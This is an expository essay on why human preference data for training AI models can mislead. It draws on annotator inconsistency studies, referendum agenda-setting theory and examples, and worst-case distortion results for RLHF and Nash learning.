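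Some verdicts would have changed whichever annotators the researchers removed. Nearly two thirds of the prompts came from the middle of the intended harm scale, where Li and colleagues expected people to disagree. If 52 of 100 people rate a prompt as harmful, a random half of the 100 will have a majority for "harmless" more than a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when they remove people at random, so it isn't clear how much of the 11.3% is related to consistency.

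The more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, a difference that is probably too large to be due to chance. Dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about half as much. This could mean that careless annotators are more lenient. It could equally mean that lenient people draw sharper distinctions between prompts on the same theme and so appear less consistent. In that case, removing them would discard a real difference of opinion and make the public look stricter than it is.

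### Repeating and rewording the question

Repeated ratings by the same person give better evidence. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

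These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classifications also depended partly on the subject. The researchers assumed that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about greetings, and then classified all the inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But changes in the options offered may also have caused those inconsistencies. PRISM's annotators could see several responses to the same prompt side by side, so an annotator with stable taste may have given a plain greeting 100 beside poor replies and 10 beside better ones.

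Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three pairs. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
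|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Similar numbers of people changed their ratings a lot in the second and third pairs, but the effects on the averages differed. For the app, increases and decreases cancelled out, so the two averages were almost the same. Random noise behaves this way, and a developer can reduce it by asking more people. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and asking more people would not remove that difference.

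Even the reactor result may not show that people invented their answers. One version of the prompt described rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other described maximising power output. Some people may reasonably have read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless management. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

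Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the dataset excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The remaining annotators also gave sensible ratings to clear-cut prompts. General carelessness, the simplest alternative explanation, is therefore unlikely, though someone who rates 150 prompts can still misread a few. On current evidence, some answers in preference datasets are noise and some depend on wording, but nobody has shown what share reflects no preference at all.

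Developers could find out more at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would reveal random answers, and reworded versions would reveal sensitivity to wording. Neither would detect annotators who interpret the task differently from one another but consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, both may give the same answers every time, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values.

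### Answers that survive a change of format

Many survey answers depend less on the questions and options offered than the examples above suggest. In the experiment on jobs, high income and job security each received almost the same share of answers whether people chose from a list or answered freely. Asking "Do you favour or oppose this?" usually gives about the same result as asking only "Do you favour this?", although naming a specific alternative often makes a large difference. When Kalton and two other colleagues reversed the order in which interviewers read out the options to four simple questions, options gained at most about 2 percentage points from being read first.

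Survey researchers often trust comparisons between groups more than overall percentages, because a question that makes everyone 10 points more likely to agree leaves the gap between young and old unchanged. Kalton and Schuman consider it reasonable in many cases, but not safe, to assume that a question affects all groups equally. In the follow-up experiments on jobs, more educated people were less likely to choose security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear link with education.

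Kalton and Schuman reviewed this evidence in 1982 and could not predict which questions would be sensitive to their form. They advised measuring anything important with several questions that differ in wording, format and context, and trusting the results that agree. A developer could do the same with preference data, for example by comparing annotators' choices between responses with their ratings of single responses and with the answers they write themselves. The written answers are especially useful because they can reveal an option that all the questions left out, which comparing differently worded questions would not do.

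## How much power does the person who sets a referendum question have?

A survey researcher can ask a question in two versions and compare the answers, but a government usually holds a referendum once, with one wording, and then acts on the result. The agenda setter, whoever decides what goes on the ballot, can sometimes use this to win approval for a policy that most voters would not have chosen themselves. The setter's power depends mainly on what happens if voters reject the proposal.

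### The proposal and the fallback

Suppose a town votes on its school budget. The median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend, wants a budget of $10 million and dislikes a budget above that as much as one equally far below it. If anyone could propose a budget, $10 million would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The median voter would form a majority with everyone who wants to spend more if the alternative were lower, and with everyone who wants to spend less if it were higher.

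Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked what happens when only one official can make a proposal and that official wants to spend as much as possible. The law fixes a fallback budget, which takes effect if the proposal fails. If the fallback is 4, the median voter would end up 6 away from the ideal by voting no, and so accepts any budget that is closer than that. The official can pass 15.9. If the fallback is 8, the most the official can pass is about 11.9. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, the limit is

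highest budget that can pass = 2 × median voter's ideal − fallback

If the fallback is already at or above the ideal, no increase can pass.

A yes vote on 15.9 therefore shows that a majority prefers it to 4, but not that anyone prefers it to 10. If three voters want to spend 9, 10 and 11, they would accept up to 14, 16 and 18 respectively. A budget of 15.9 would pass by two to one, although all three would rather spend 11.

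Someone who hears only that the town approved a budget of 15.9 would badly overestimate what the town wanted, but someone who also knows that the fallback was 4 can learn more from the vote. If every voter prefers the budget closer to their ideal, those who vote yes want more than 9.95, the midpoint between 4 and 15.9. A narrow win therefore means the median voter's ideal is very close to 9.95.

Voters can gain by giving up some of their power to reject spending. If the law let the official spend 8 without a vote, the final budget would fall from 15.9 to 11.9, because the official could no longer threaten the town with a budget of 4. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to proposals in the 1970s for "zero-base budgeting", under which Congress would regularly review federal programmes from a starting point of zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but a fallback of zero might help an agency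 get more money for a programme that Congress was unwilling to lose.

The simple formula assumes that people's preferences are symmetric. Romer and Rosenthal show that if they aren't, the voter whose support the official needs may not be the median voter, and may be a different voter when the fallback changes. They also assume that the official knows what voters want, that everyone votes, and that there is only one vote. In a later chapter, *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

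### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good test because the fallback there had little to do with what schools needed at the time. Without a vote, each district could raise an amount based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. In many districts this amount was zero. Some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that voted on school budgets for 1971–72. It estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials in districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than officials just above it, after allowing for incomes, the tax cost to households and the number of children. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 4% to 25%. This supports the idea that officials can ask for more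 when a no vote would close the schools.

The simple model fits less well above the threshold, where it predicts that proposals should fall as the fallback rises. Instead, they rose slightly. Romer and Rosenthal's extended model allows proposals to rise or fall when turnout is uncertain, so the result neither refutes nor supports it.

Officials also benefited from voters' ignorance of state grants. The grants averaged $229 per student and were part of the fallback, but people voted almost as if they didn't exist. If voters had counted the grants, nearly every district's fallback would have been above the threshold. In a substantial number of districts, then, the threat worked because voters thought the fallback was worse than it was.

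Officials who lost a budget vote could try again. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 19 proposed the same amount or slightly more the second time, and only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suspect that more supporters voted as closure came nearer, and that some opponents changed their minds. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then passed the identical one after more women with school-age children voted. If something similar happened in Oregon, the final yes vote partly reflected how many times officials had asked.

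A change in Oregon's law gives more direct evidence of the fallback's effect. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars if voters rejected a budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. But setters don't always push for the maximum. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied school budget votes in 544 New York districts and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted.

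### What a series of votes can reach

A setter who controls the sequence of proposals can in theory achieve much more when people vote on two or more issues together than when they vote on a single number, such as a school budget.

The best-known result is from McKelvey (1976). *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* proves that, under certain assumptions, a setter can start from any option and reach any other through a series of majority votes. The proof assumes that each voter prefers options closer to an ideal point, that people vote honestly between two options at a time, and that every option can be beaten by some other. The last assumption fails when there is only one issue, because no option can beat the median voter's ideal. With two or more issues, an unbeatable option exists only in the rare case where the voters' ideals balance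 around a single point.

For example, a council of three decides how much to spend on parks and roads. Ana wants 40 for each. Ben wants 100 for parks and 40 for roads, and Carla wants 40 for parks and 100 for roads. The current budget is 60 for each. The chair, who wants to spend almost nothing, proposes three changes in turn. The table gives each member's distance from their ideal, so lower is better.

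| Budget (parks, roads) | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who prefers it to the budget above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| 79, 79 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Ben and Carla |
| 79, 2 | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | Ana and Ben |
| 2, 2 | 53.7 | 105.1 | 105.1 | Ana and Carla |

Each proposal wins by two to one, yet all three members end up much worse off than they started. At every step, the chair offers two members a small gain at the third member's expense, and the pair who gain changes from step to step. The three equal groups described earlier formed the same kind of cycle, but here it runs through the whole range of possible budgets.

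*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves a similar result without the assumption about distances. The result holds for almost any smooth enough preferences, provided that no two people's preferences coincide even over a small region. The setter can reach virtually any option, including one that everybody considers worse than some alternative.

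Both theorems prove that a path exists, but they don't prove that anyone will find it or that a council will follow it. For that to happen, the chair has to know what all three members want and be the only one who can make proposals. If Ben could propose the original budget again, it would win unanimously. The members must also vote on each change without thinking about the next, and the voting has to stop when the chair likes the result.

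A long path also takes many votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller studied this using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has at least half the voters on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other side. A single majority vote can move the outcome farther from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter. For this council the diameter is about 35, and the final budget is about 75 farther from the centre than the first, so the chair needed at least three votes to reach it. Moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, and Feld and colleagues expect realistic agendas to end somewhere in the middle.

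### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was about to decide which aircraft to buy. They had opinions about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda, so they tried to steer the decision. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members still disagreed strongly. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

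With that many options, the members couldn't vote on every pair. An agenda divides the options into groups, the members vote on which group to keep, and they repeat this until one option is left. The order of the questions can then decide the winner. Here is a simplified club with three possible fleets:

- 35% of members prefer a large fleet with a luxury aircraft, then a large plain fleet, then a small fleet with a luxury aircraft.
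- 25% prefer the large plain fleet, then the large one with a luxury aircraft, then the small one.
- 40% prefer the small fleet, then the large plain one, then the large one with a luxury aircraft.

At each vote, members choose the group that contains their favourite among the remaining fleets. If the first question is about size, "large" wins by 60% to 40%. The members then reject the luxury aircraft by 65% to 35%, and the club buys the large plain fleet. If the first question is whether to buy a luxury aircraft, "yes" wins by 75% to 25%, which eliminates the plain fleet. "Large" then wins by 60% to 40%, so the club buys a large fleet with a luxury aircraft, although 65% of members prefer the plain fleet. The plain fleet is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it would beat each rival in a head-to-head vote, but the second agenda never includes such a vote.

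Levine and Plott designed their agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. One meeting can't show what the club would have done under a different agenda, so they also ran laboratory experiments, in which different agendas could lead groups to different choices. They concluded that it seemed possible, "within a range of circumstances", to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range was. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), adds that the experiments had clearly established the effect only in groups whose members could hardly talk to each other.

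Communication matters because members who discuss their preferences can predict the outcome of an agenda. In the simplified club, the 40% who want a small fleet vote for a luxury aircraft in the first round and end up with the fleet they like least. If they had considered the next vote, they could have joined the 25% who opposed the luxury aircraft and got their second choice.

### Australia's republic

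Setters in national politics are harder to study because nobody can rerun a referendum with a different ballot. But the results can show how much a vote on a single proposal leaves unknown about what voters want.

In November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and Governor-General with a president appointed by a two-thirds majority of Parliament. The proposal lost by 54.9% to 45.1% and failed in every state. Yet about two thirds of voters had favoured a republic in 1998, according to the Australian Election Study, a regular academic survey.

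The campaign could explain part of the difference, but the questions also differed. People answering the survey could imagine whichever republic they liked, while the referendum specified one. Many republicans wanted the public to elect the president, and some of them campaigned for a no vote alongside monarchists.

A majority can favour "a republic" even if every particular kind of republic would lose to the monarchy. Suppose that 35% of voters want an appointed president, 30% want an elected one and 35% want to keep the monarchy, and that all the republicans prefer the monarchy to the other kind of republic. A survey would accurately show 65% in favour of a republic, but a referendum would just as accurately show that voters prefer the monarchy to an appointed president by 65% to 35%, or to an elected one by 70% to 30%.

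The prime minister, John Howard, was a monarchist, but this doesn't mean he rigged the ballot against a republic. The proposal was based on a model that a constitutional convention had backed the year before by 73 votes to 57, with 22 abstentions. Half the delegates were elected and half appointed. Nobody knows whether a directly elected president would have won, because Australia has never held a referendum on that option.

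### Puerto Rico's "none of the above"

In a December 1998 referendum, Puerto Ricans could choose one of four descriptions of the island's relationship with the United States or "none of the above", which won with 50.3% of the vote. Statehood received 46.5%, independence 2.5%, free association 0.3%, and the existing commonwealth, as the ballot described it, less than 0.1%.

The commonwealth option received almost no votes because the party that supported it rejected the ballot's description of it. The governing party, which favoured statehood, had written the law for the vote, and the ballot described the commonwealth as a territory under the authority of Congress. The commonwealth's supporters urged people to vote for "none of the above". Statehood received about 94% of the votes for the other options.

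That figure is only arithmetic, since many people would have voted differently or stayed at home. A later vote, in 2012, comes closer to a test. Its second question asked which of three alternatives to the existing status people preferred, and didn't offer the existing status or "none of the above" as answers. Statehood won 61% of the valid votes, but almost half a million people left the question blank. Statehood's share of all ballots was about 44%, close to its result in 1998. Supporters and opponents of statehood could both claim a majority, depending on whether they counted the blank ballots.

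The vote for "None of the above" showed that the listed options didn't satisfy a majority, but not what the majority wanted. It combined the votes of people who wanted a better definition of the commonwealth with those of anyone else who objected to the list or to the vote itself.

### New Zealand's flag

New Zealand split the decision about its flag into two referendums. A government-appointed panel chose four designs from more than 10,000 suggestions, and Parliament added a fifth, Red Peak, after a public campaign for it. In late 2015, voters ranked the five designs. Two nearly identical silver fern designs came first and second. After votes for the other designs had transferred to voters' next choices, the black, white and blue version beat the red, white and blue one by 50.6% to 49.4%. In March 2016, the winner lost to the existing flag by 43.3% to 56.7%.

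This process gave the public more control than a single vote on a design picked by the government would have. It also made the fallback clear. But the second result shows only that a majority preferred the existing flag to that fern. Some people who voted for the old flag may have wanted a different new one. The first referendum's ballot gave voters no way to say whether they wanted a change at all. Nearly one ballot in ten was blank or otherwise informal, and some voters cast these ballots as a protest.

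The campaign for Red Peak succeeded in getting it on the ballot, where it received about 9% of first preferences. Without the campaign, the vote couldn't have shown that the design wasn't very popular.

### What limits a setter

The most direct check on the setter's power is to let someone else make a proposal. In the school example, an official who asks for 15.9 risks losing to a group that can put 10 on the ballot. But if organising a rival proposal is costly, the group won't bother when the official's figure is only slightly too high, so the official keeps some power. Initiatives let citizens put a proposal on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, but the citizens who write them become setters too. Romer and Rosenthal thought their model could apply to California's initiatives because writing an alternative and getting it onto the ballot is expensive.

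Voters can resist a setter without understanding every detail of a proposal. Lupia (1992) studied when initiatives and referendums serve the majority and when they serve a well-organised minority, assuming that voters know more about the current policy than about the proposal. Endorsements can help these voters if they know what the endorser wants. The amount a group spends to get a measure onto the ballot can also be informative, since the group probably expects the change to be worth at least that much.

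Switzerland lets voters compare more than two outcomes. Citizens can propose a constitutional amendment, called an initiative, by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months, and Parliament may answer with a counter-proposal. Until 1987, voters could not approve both. If 30% preferred the initiative, 30% the counter-proposal and 40% no change, both could fail even though 60% wanted change. Voters can now approve both and answer a third question about which they prefer if both pass. In this example, if everyone who wanted change approved both, each would get 60%, and the third question would decide which one takes effect. The ballot still contains only the versions that the initiative's organisers and Parliament wrote.

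Voters who expect another vote can also reject a proposal in the hope of a better one. This works only if the setter changes the proposal after a defeat. In Oregon, where officials often came back with nearly the same budget, voters would have gained little by waiting.

Other rules limit the sequence of proposals. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, examined voting on one issue at a time as an answer to the cycles in McKelvey's theorem. On the council above, the median wish is 40 for parks and 40 for roads. At that budget, no majority wants to change either figure alone, so the cycling stops. But this is Ana's ideal budget, and Ben and Carla both prefer the original 60 and 60, which they can't restore because the rule forbids changing both figures in one proposal. A rule that takes power away from the chair can therefore favour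 one member, and whoever chooses the rule partly decides the outcome.

### From ballots to preference data

An AI developer controls the options in a preference comparison, as a setter does in a referendum. If the developer pairs cheerful responses only with rude ones, a 90% win rate for cheerfulness doesn't show that it is the best tone, just as the vote for 15.9 didn't show that 15.9 was the best budget. Unlike a bare referendum result, preference data record the losing response as well as the winning one, so anyone with access to the data can check what the favoured responses were compared with. Readers can't check this from a published win rate alone, just as they can't learn the fallback from a report that gives only the winning budget.

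The threat in Romer and Rosenthal's model mostly doesn't apply to preference comparisons. An Oregon voter knew that a no vote might close the schools, but an annotator rarely knows what the language model will do if they reject a response, and picking the other response doesn't put it into effect. Annotators' choices also don't bind the developer, which can train the model as it likes without winning a majority. The developer's control over the options matters most when it wants to cite people's choices to justify what it did.

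Annotators also have less chance than most voters to notice how someone has arranged the options. They usually work separately and see a small part of the data, which resembles the conditions under which Levine and Plott's agendas worked best. No opposition party warns them about the options, whereas one warned voters in Puerto Rico.

McKelvey's theorem suggests a further risk for developers who compare each new version of a model only with the one before. People could prefer every version to its predecessor and still like the latest one less than the first. Bakshi and colleagues found little sign of such cycles in Arena votes, but those votes compared whole models across many prompts, while a developer might be making a long series of small changes to tone or caution. The developer could check for a cycle by having people compare the latest version directly with a much older one.

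## Would a random sample of comparisons be enough?

Suppose a developer gives up its power to set the agenda by drawing annotators at random from the population and both responses in each pair at random from a fixed list. With enough answers, the data would show how often the population chooses each response over any other, but not, in general, which response benefits people most on average. This is because a choice shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly.

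### Two populations with the same answers

Let each person have a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, which measures how much it benefits them. People choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own utilities:

P(a person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u_A − u_B)))

The number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who gains 0.1 more utility from A than from B picks A 62% of the time, and someone who gains 1.0 more picks A 99.3% of the time.

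In population 1, 70% of people favour A by 0.3 and 30% favour B by 1.0. A's share of all choices is

0.7 × 81.76% + 0.3 × 0.67% = 57.4%

but A's average advantage in utility is

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.09

so B is better on average. In population 2, everyone favours A by about 0.06, and A again wins 57.4% of choices. If each person answers once, the two populations produce the same data, however many people take part. A developer who trains its model towards A gives population 2 what is best for it and population 1 what is worse.

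The votes are misleading because the probability of choosing an option can't exceed 100%, however strongly someone prefers it. The people who favour B in population 1 care more than three times as much as the others, but their choices are only about one and a half times as far from an even split (49 percentage points instead of 32). *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on combining feedback from people who disagree, likewise finds that the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn average utility from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ.

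A second answer from each person would distinguish the two populations. If the two answers are independent, both favour A for 46.8% of people in population 1 and 33.0% in population 2. A few hundred people would be enough to detect the difference.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this into a general measure of lasting disagreement between people. The measure is the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In population 1, two people disagree 49% of the time, but a person contradicts their own earlier answer only 21% of the time. In population 2, both rates are 49%, so the difference is zero.

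They also show that a forced choice can hide a lack of preference. An even split might mean that people waver, that half the population firmly prefers one response and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. A developer might average the answers in the first case, offer both styles in the second and ask a better question in the third. Asking people the same question repeatedly reveals who has a firm preference. A "no preference" button reveals who has none, unless people press it just to save effort, as some seemed to do in the household surveys described earlier.

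### How much benefit can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio that they adapt from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's result

They assume unlimited data and take the worst ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best result. They prove that if each person makes one comparison and the list of responses is long, every method has a distortion of at least

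(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose one reply on a long list includes a warning about a drug interaction. About 2.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from this reply and nothing from the others. Everyone else finds the warning slightly annoying, so they get nothing from that reply and 0.01 from each of the others. At β = 5, every comparison then splits almost evenly, and a small adjustment to the minority's size makes the split exact. No method can then use the comparisons to identify the reply with the warning, and a guess will almost always miss it, although that reply's average utility is about two and a half times that of any other. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about 39 times as far from an even split. Dividing 100 by 39 gives roughly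 the 2.5 in the bound.

Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't remove this limit for RLHF or Nash learning, which trains a language model towards responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. The limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an option beaten by every other option. To do better, a method would have to use information about which answers came from the same person.

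The table gives the results of Gölz and colleagues for both methods.

| Method and conditions | Worst-case distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, under all the conditions below | Equal to the lower bound | 2.5 |
| RLHF, independent draws, model free to change | Above the lower bound, at most its square | Between 2.5 and 6.4 |
| RLHF, independent draws, model must stay near its starting point | Grows at least exponentially with β | No single figure |
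| RLHF, correlated pairs | No upper limit | No upper limit |

RLHF does worse when the language model must stay near its starting point, because the reward model may be least accurate about the responses that the language model can write. Suppose 97% of people get a utility of 1 from response C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the other 3% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. If C appears 150 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, the scores of A and B depend mostly on how often they beat C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2%, so B gets a higher score than A. This does no harm if the language model can learn to write C, which scores highest. But if it almost never writes C at the start and the penalty for change keeps it that way, training pushes it towards B, which has an average utility of 0.03, whereas A would give 0.19. Nash learning would favour A, which beats B 71% of the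 time.

### Random pairs can still be correlated

A developer can draw pairs at random and still get a misleading result if the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws. For example, the developer might pick a version of its model at random but always compare that version with the previous one.

Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses for three equal groups of people. At each step, they find the group that benefits most from the current response, take away its whole benefit, and give each of the other two groups a bit less than half of that amount. Two groups out of three prefer the new response, but the total benefit falls. These are the first four responses at β = 5:

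| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Wins against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the reward model scores each response higher than the one before, so the last response scores highest. The first response would win 56% of direct comparisons with the fourth, but these are too rare to affect the scores much. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of its last response falls towards zero, so the ratio of the best response's average utility to that of the response RLHF picks has no upper limit. The council chair in the previous section cut the budget in a similar way, through a series of small changes that each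 had a majority.

Nash learning's bound is still 2.5 here, because uneven sampling doesn't affect it as long as every pair is sometimes compared and the data are unlimited.

Gölz and colleagues raise the same worry about the uneven sampling Chatbot Arena used at the time. Arena's votes don't record utility, so they can't show how much average utility its ranking loses, if any.

### These are worst cases

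None of these results measures how much benefit a typical developer loses. The unlimited distortion requires a very long chain, and after three steps the loss is only about a fifth. Nobody has shown that real annotators' preferences resemble any of these constructions.

Gölz and colleagues consider the bound for Nash learning reasonable. If people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero benefit. If every reply in the drug example gave everyone an extra 1 point of utility, people would make the same choices, but the best reply would be only about 1.5% better than the others. The absolute loss would still be about 0.015 points per person, and the few users who needed the warning would still lose its whole benefit.

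### How many times must each person answer?

Two answers per person can distinguish populations 1 and 2, but they aren't enough to find the average utility of every possible population. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many times each person must compare the same two models on the same task for a developer to rank the models by average utility.

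If a person picks A with probability p, and q is 1 − p, the Bradley–Terry formula makes their utility gap equal to ln(p/q)/β. The logarithm can be written as an endless sum:

ln(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The chance that three answers from a person all favour A is p³, so three answers give an unbiased estimate of that term. With d answers from each person, a developer can estimate the first d terms and average the estimates over many people. The error from the omitted terms shrinks exponentially as d grows.

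If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, the number of repeats needed is therefore of order log(1/Δ), so each halving of Δ adds only a fixed number of answers per person. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case. The obvious approach is to estimate each person's gap separately, cap it at the largest possible value and average the results. This needs at least order 1/Δ² repeats, and each halving of Δ quadruples that minimum, because the cap means that an estimate for someone with the strongest possible preference can be too low but never too high.

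They also propose a method that collects a random number of answers from each person, with only a few people having to answer many times. The average number of answers per person then stays constant however small Δ is.

The constant hidden in "of order" can be large. Since p² − q² equals p − q, the second term is always half the first, so a second answer adds nothing to this estimate. In population 1, the sum favours A until each person has answered 21 times, and then correctly favours B. Another method might need fewer answers, but few annotators would judge the same pair even ten times.

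Aiyer and Shao also assume that the developer knows β, that β is the same for everyone, and that each answer is independent of the last. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes their preference look stronger than it is. Repeats also can't separate weak preferences from careless answers. A person who picks A 60% of the time may barely care which response they get, or may care a lot but read quickly. Existing datasets rarely have enough votes per person to try this method. Arena's dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and a user's votes may be about different tasks or models.

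### Choosing among three responses

Another way to learn more from each person is to show them more than two responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one anonymous choice between two responses per person isn't enough to reveal the groups within a population, but that one favourite out of three can be.

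Suppose half of a population wants formal replies and the other half wants casual ones just as strongly. Every pairwise comparison would split evenly, as it would if nobody cared about formality. If each person instead chose among a formal reply, a casual one and one halfway between, the results would differ. Assuming people would pick their preferred extreme over the opposite one 99.3% of the time, the halfway reply would get only 7.5% of choices and each extreme about 46%. If nobody cared, each reply would get a third. One three-way choice per person is therefore enough to show that there are two camps.

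This result holds only if each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows, such as formality or length, and only the weights differ between people. It also requires an unlimited number of people and responses that vary enough in every feature. A third response wouldn't help if it differed only in a feature nobody measured. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model of choice in which utilities follow a bell curve and can be correlated across responses. Pairwise choices aren't enough to identify that model, but picking the best of three is.

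If those conditions held, a developer could find average utility from pairs alone by comparing responses that barely differ. The logistic curve is almost straight for small utility gaps, so votes count nearly in proportion to how much people care. If the gaps in population 1 were a tenth as large, B would win 51% of choices instead of 43%. This works only if the developer can shrink the gaps by the same factor for everyone, and measuring such a narrow lead takes many votes.

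### When people never contradict themselves

All these methods infer how much people care from how inconsistent their choices are. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, even when the preference is slight, repeating a question provides no new information.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study this case in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons and can request new ones at any time. They also assume that a language model learns a set of strategies in its initial training, such as answering directly or checking its work, and that later training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

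Here is a version of their simplest example, with three prompts that the model can't distinguish:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use an unusual method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Checking every step is clearly the best default, but it comes second on every prompt. Answering directly beats it on two of the three prompts and has the highest Borda score, so RLHF selects it. If checking scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 instead, answering directly would be the right default, but annotators would make the same choices, so the comparisons alone aren't enough to tell which case is true.

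Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any starting model and any training method. For any such combination, some set of utilities makes the result worse than the best achievable one by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of strategies. Gölz and colleagues' bound depends on disagreement between people, but this one applies even if a single person judges everything, because the prompts take the place of voters. Zhao and colleagues also state that a limit remains when choices are noisy and follow a form of the Bradley–Terry model. Their result, like the distortion results, describes a worst case, but it suggests why preference data have been more useful for training tone than for training careful reasoning, which often looks unnecessary on any one prompt.

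One proposed remedy is to have people score responses directly. Unlike comparisons, scores can show how strongly people prefer one response to another. But one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, so adding up scores requires the disputed assumption that benefits are comparable across people. Information about the annotators also helps. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even a minimal amount can improve the result, and full feedback from each type of user is enough to learn the best single policy for the population.

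### What random pairs can recover

With enough answers to every pair, a random sample shows which of any two responses on the list the majority prefers. About 9,400 independent answers would be enough to estimate A's 57.4% share to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. The developer can therefore find the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, if the list has one.

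This majority of choices, however, matches the majority of people only if people choose fairly consistently. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 0.02 and 40% favour B by 1.0. At β = 5, the first group picks almost at random and the second almost always picks B, so B wins 68% of choices although most people slightly prefer A. Here the votes agree with average utility and disagree with a headcount, the opposite of population 1. The recorded share depends on both how many people prefer a response and how strongly they prefer it, and a developer can't separate the two with only one answer per person.

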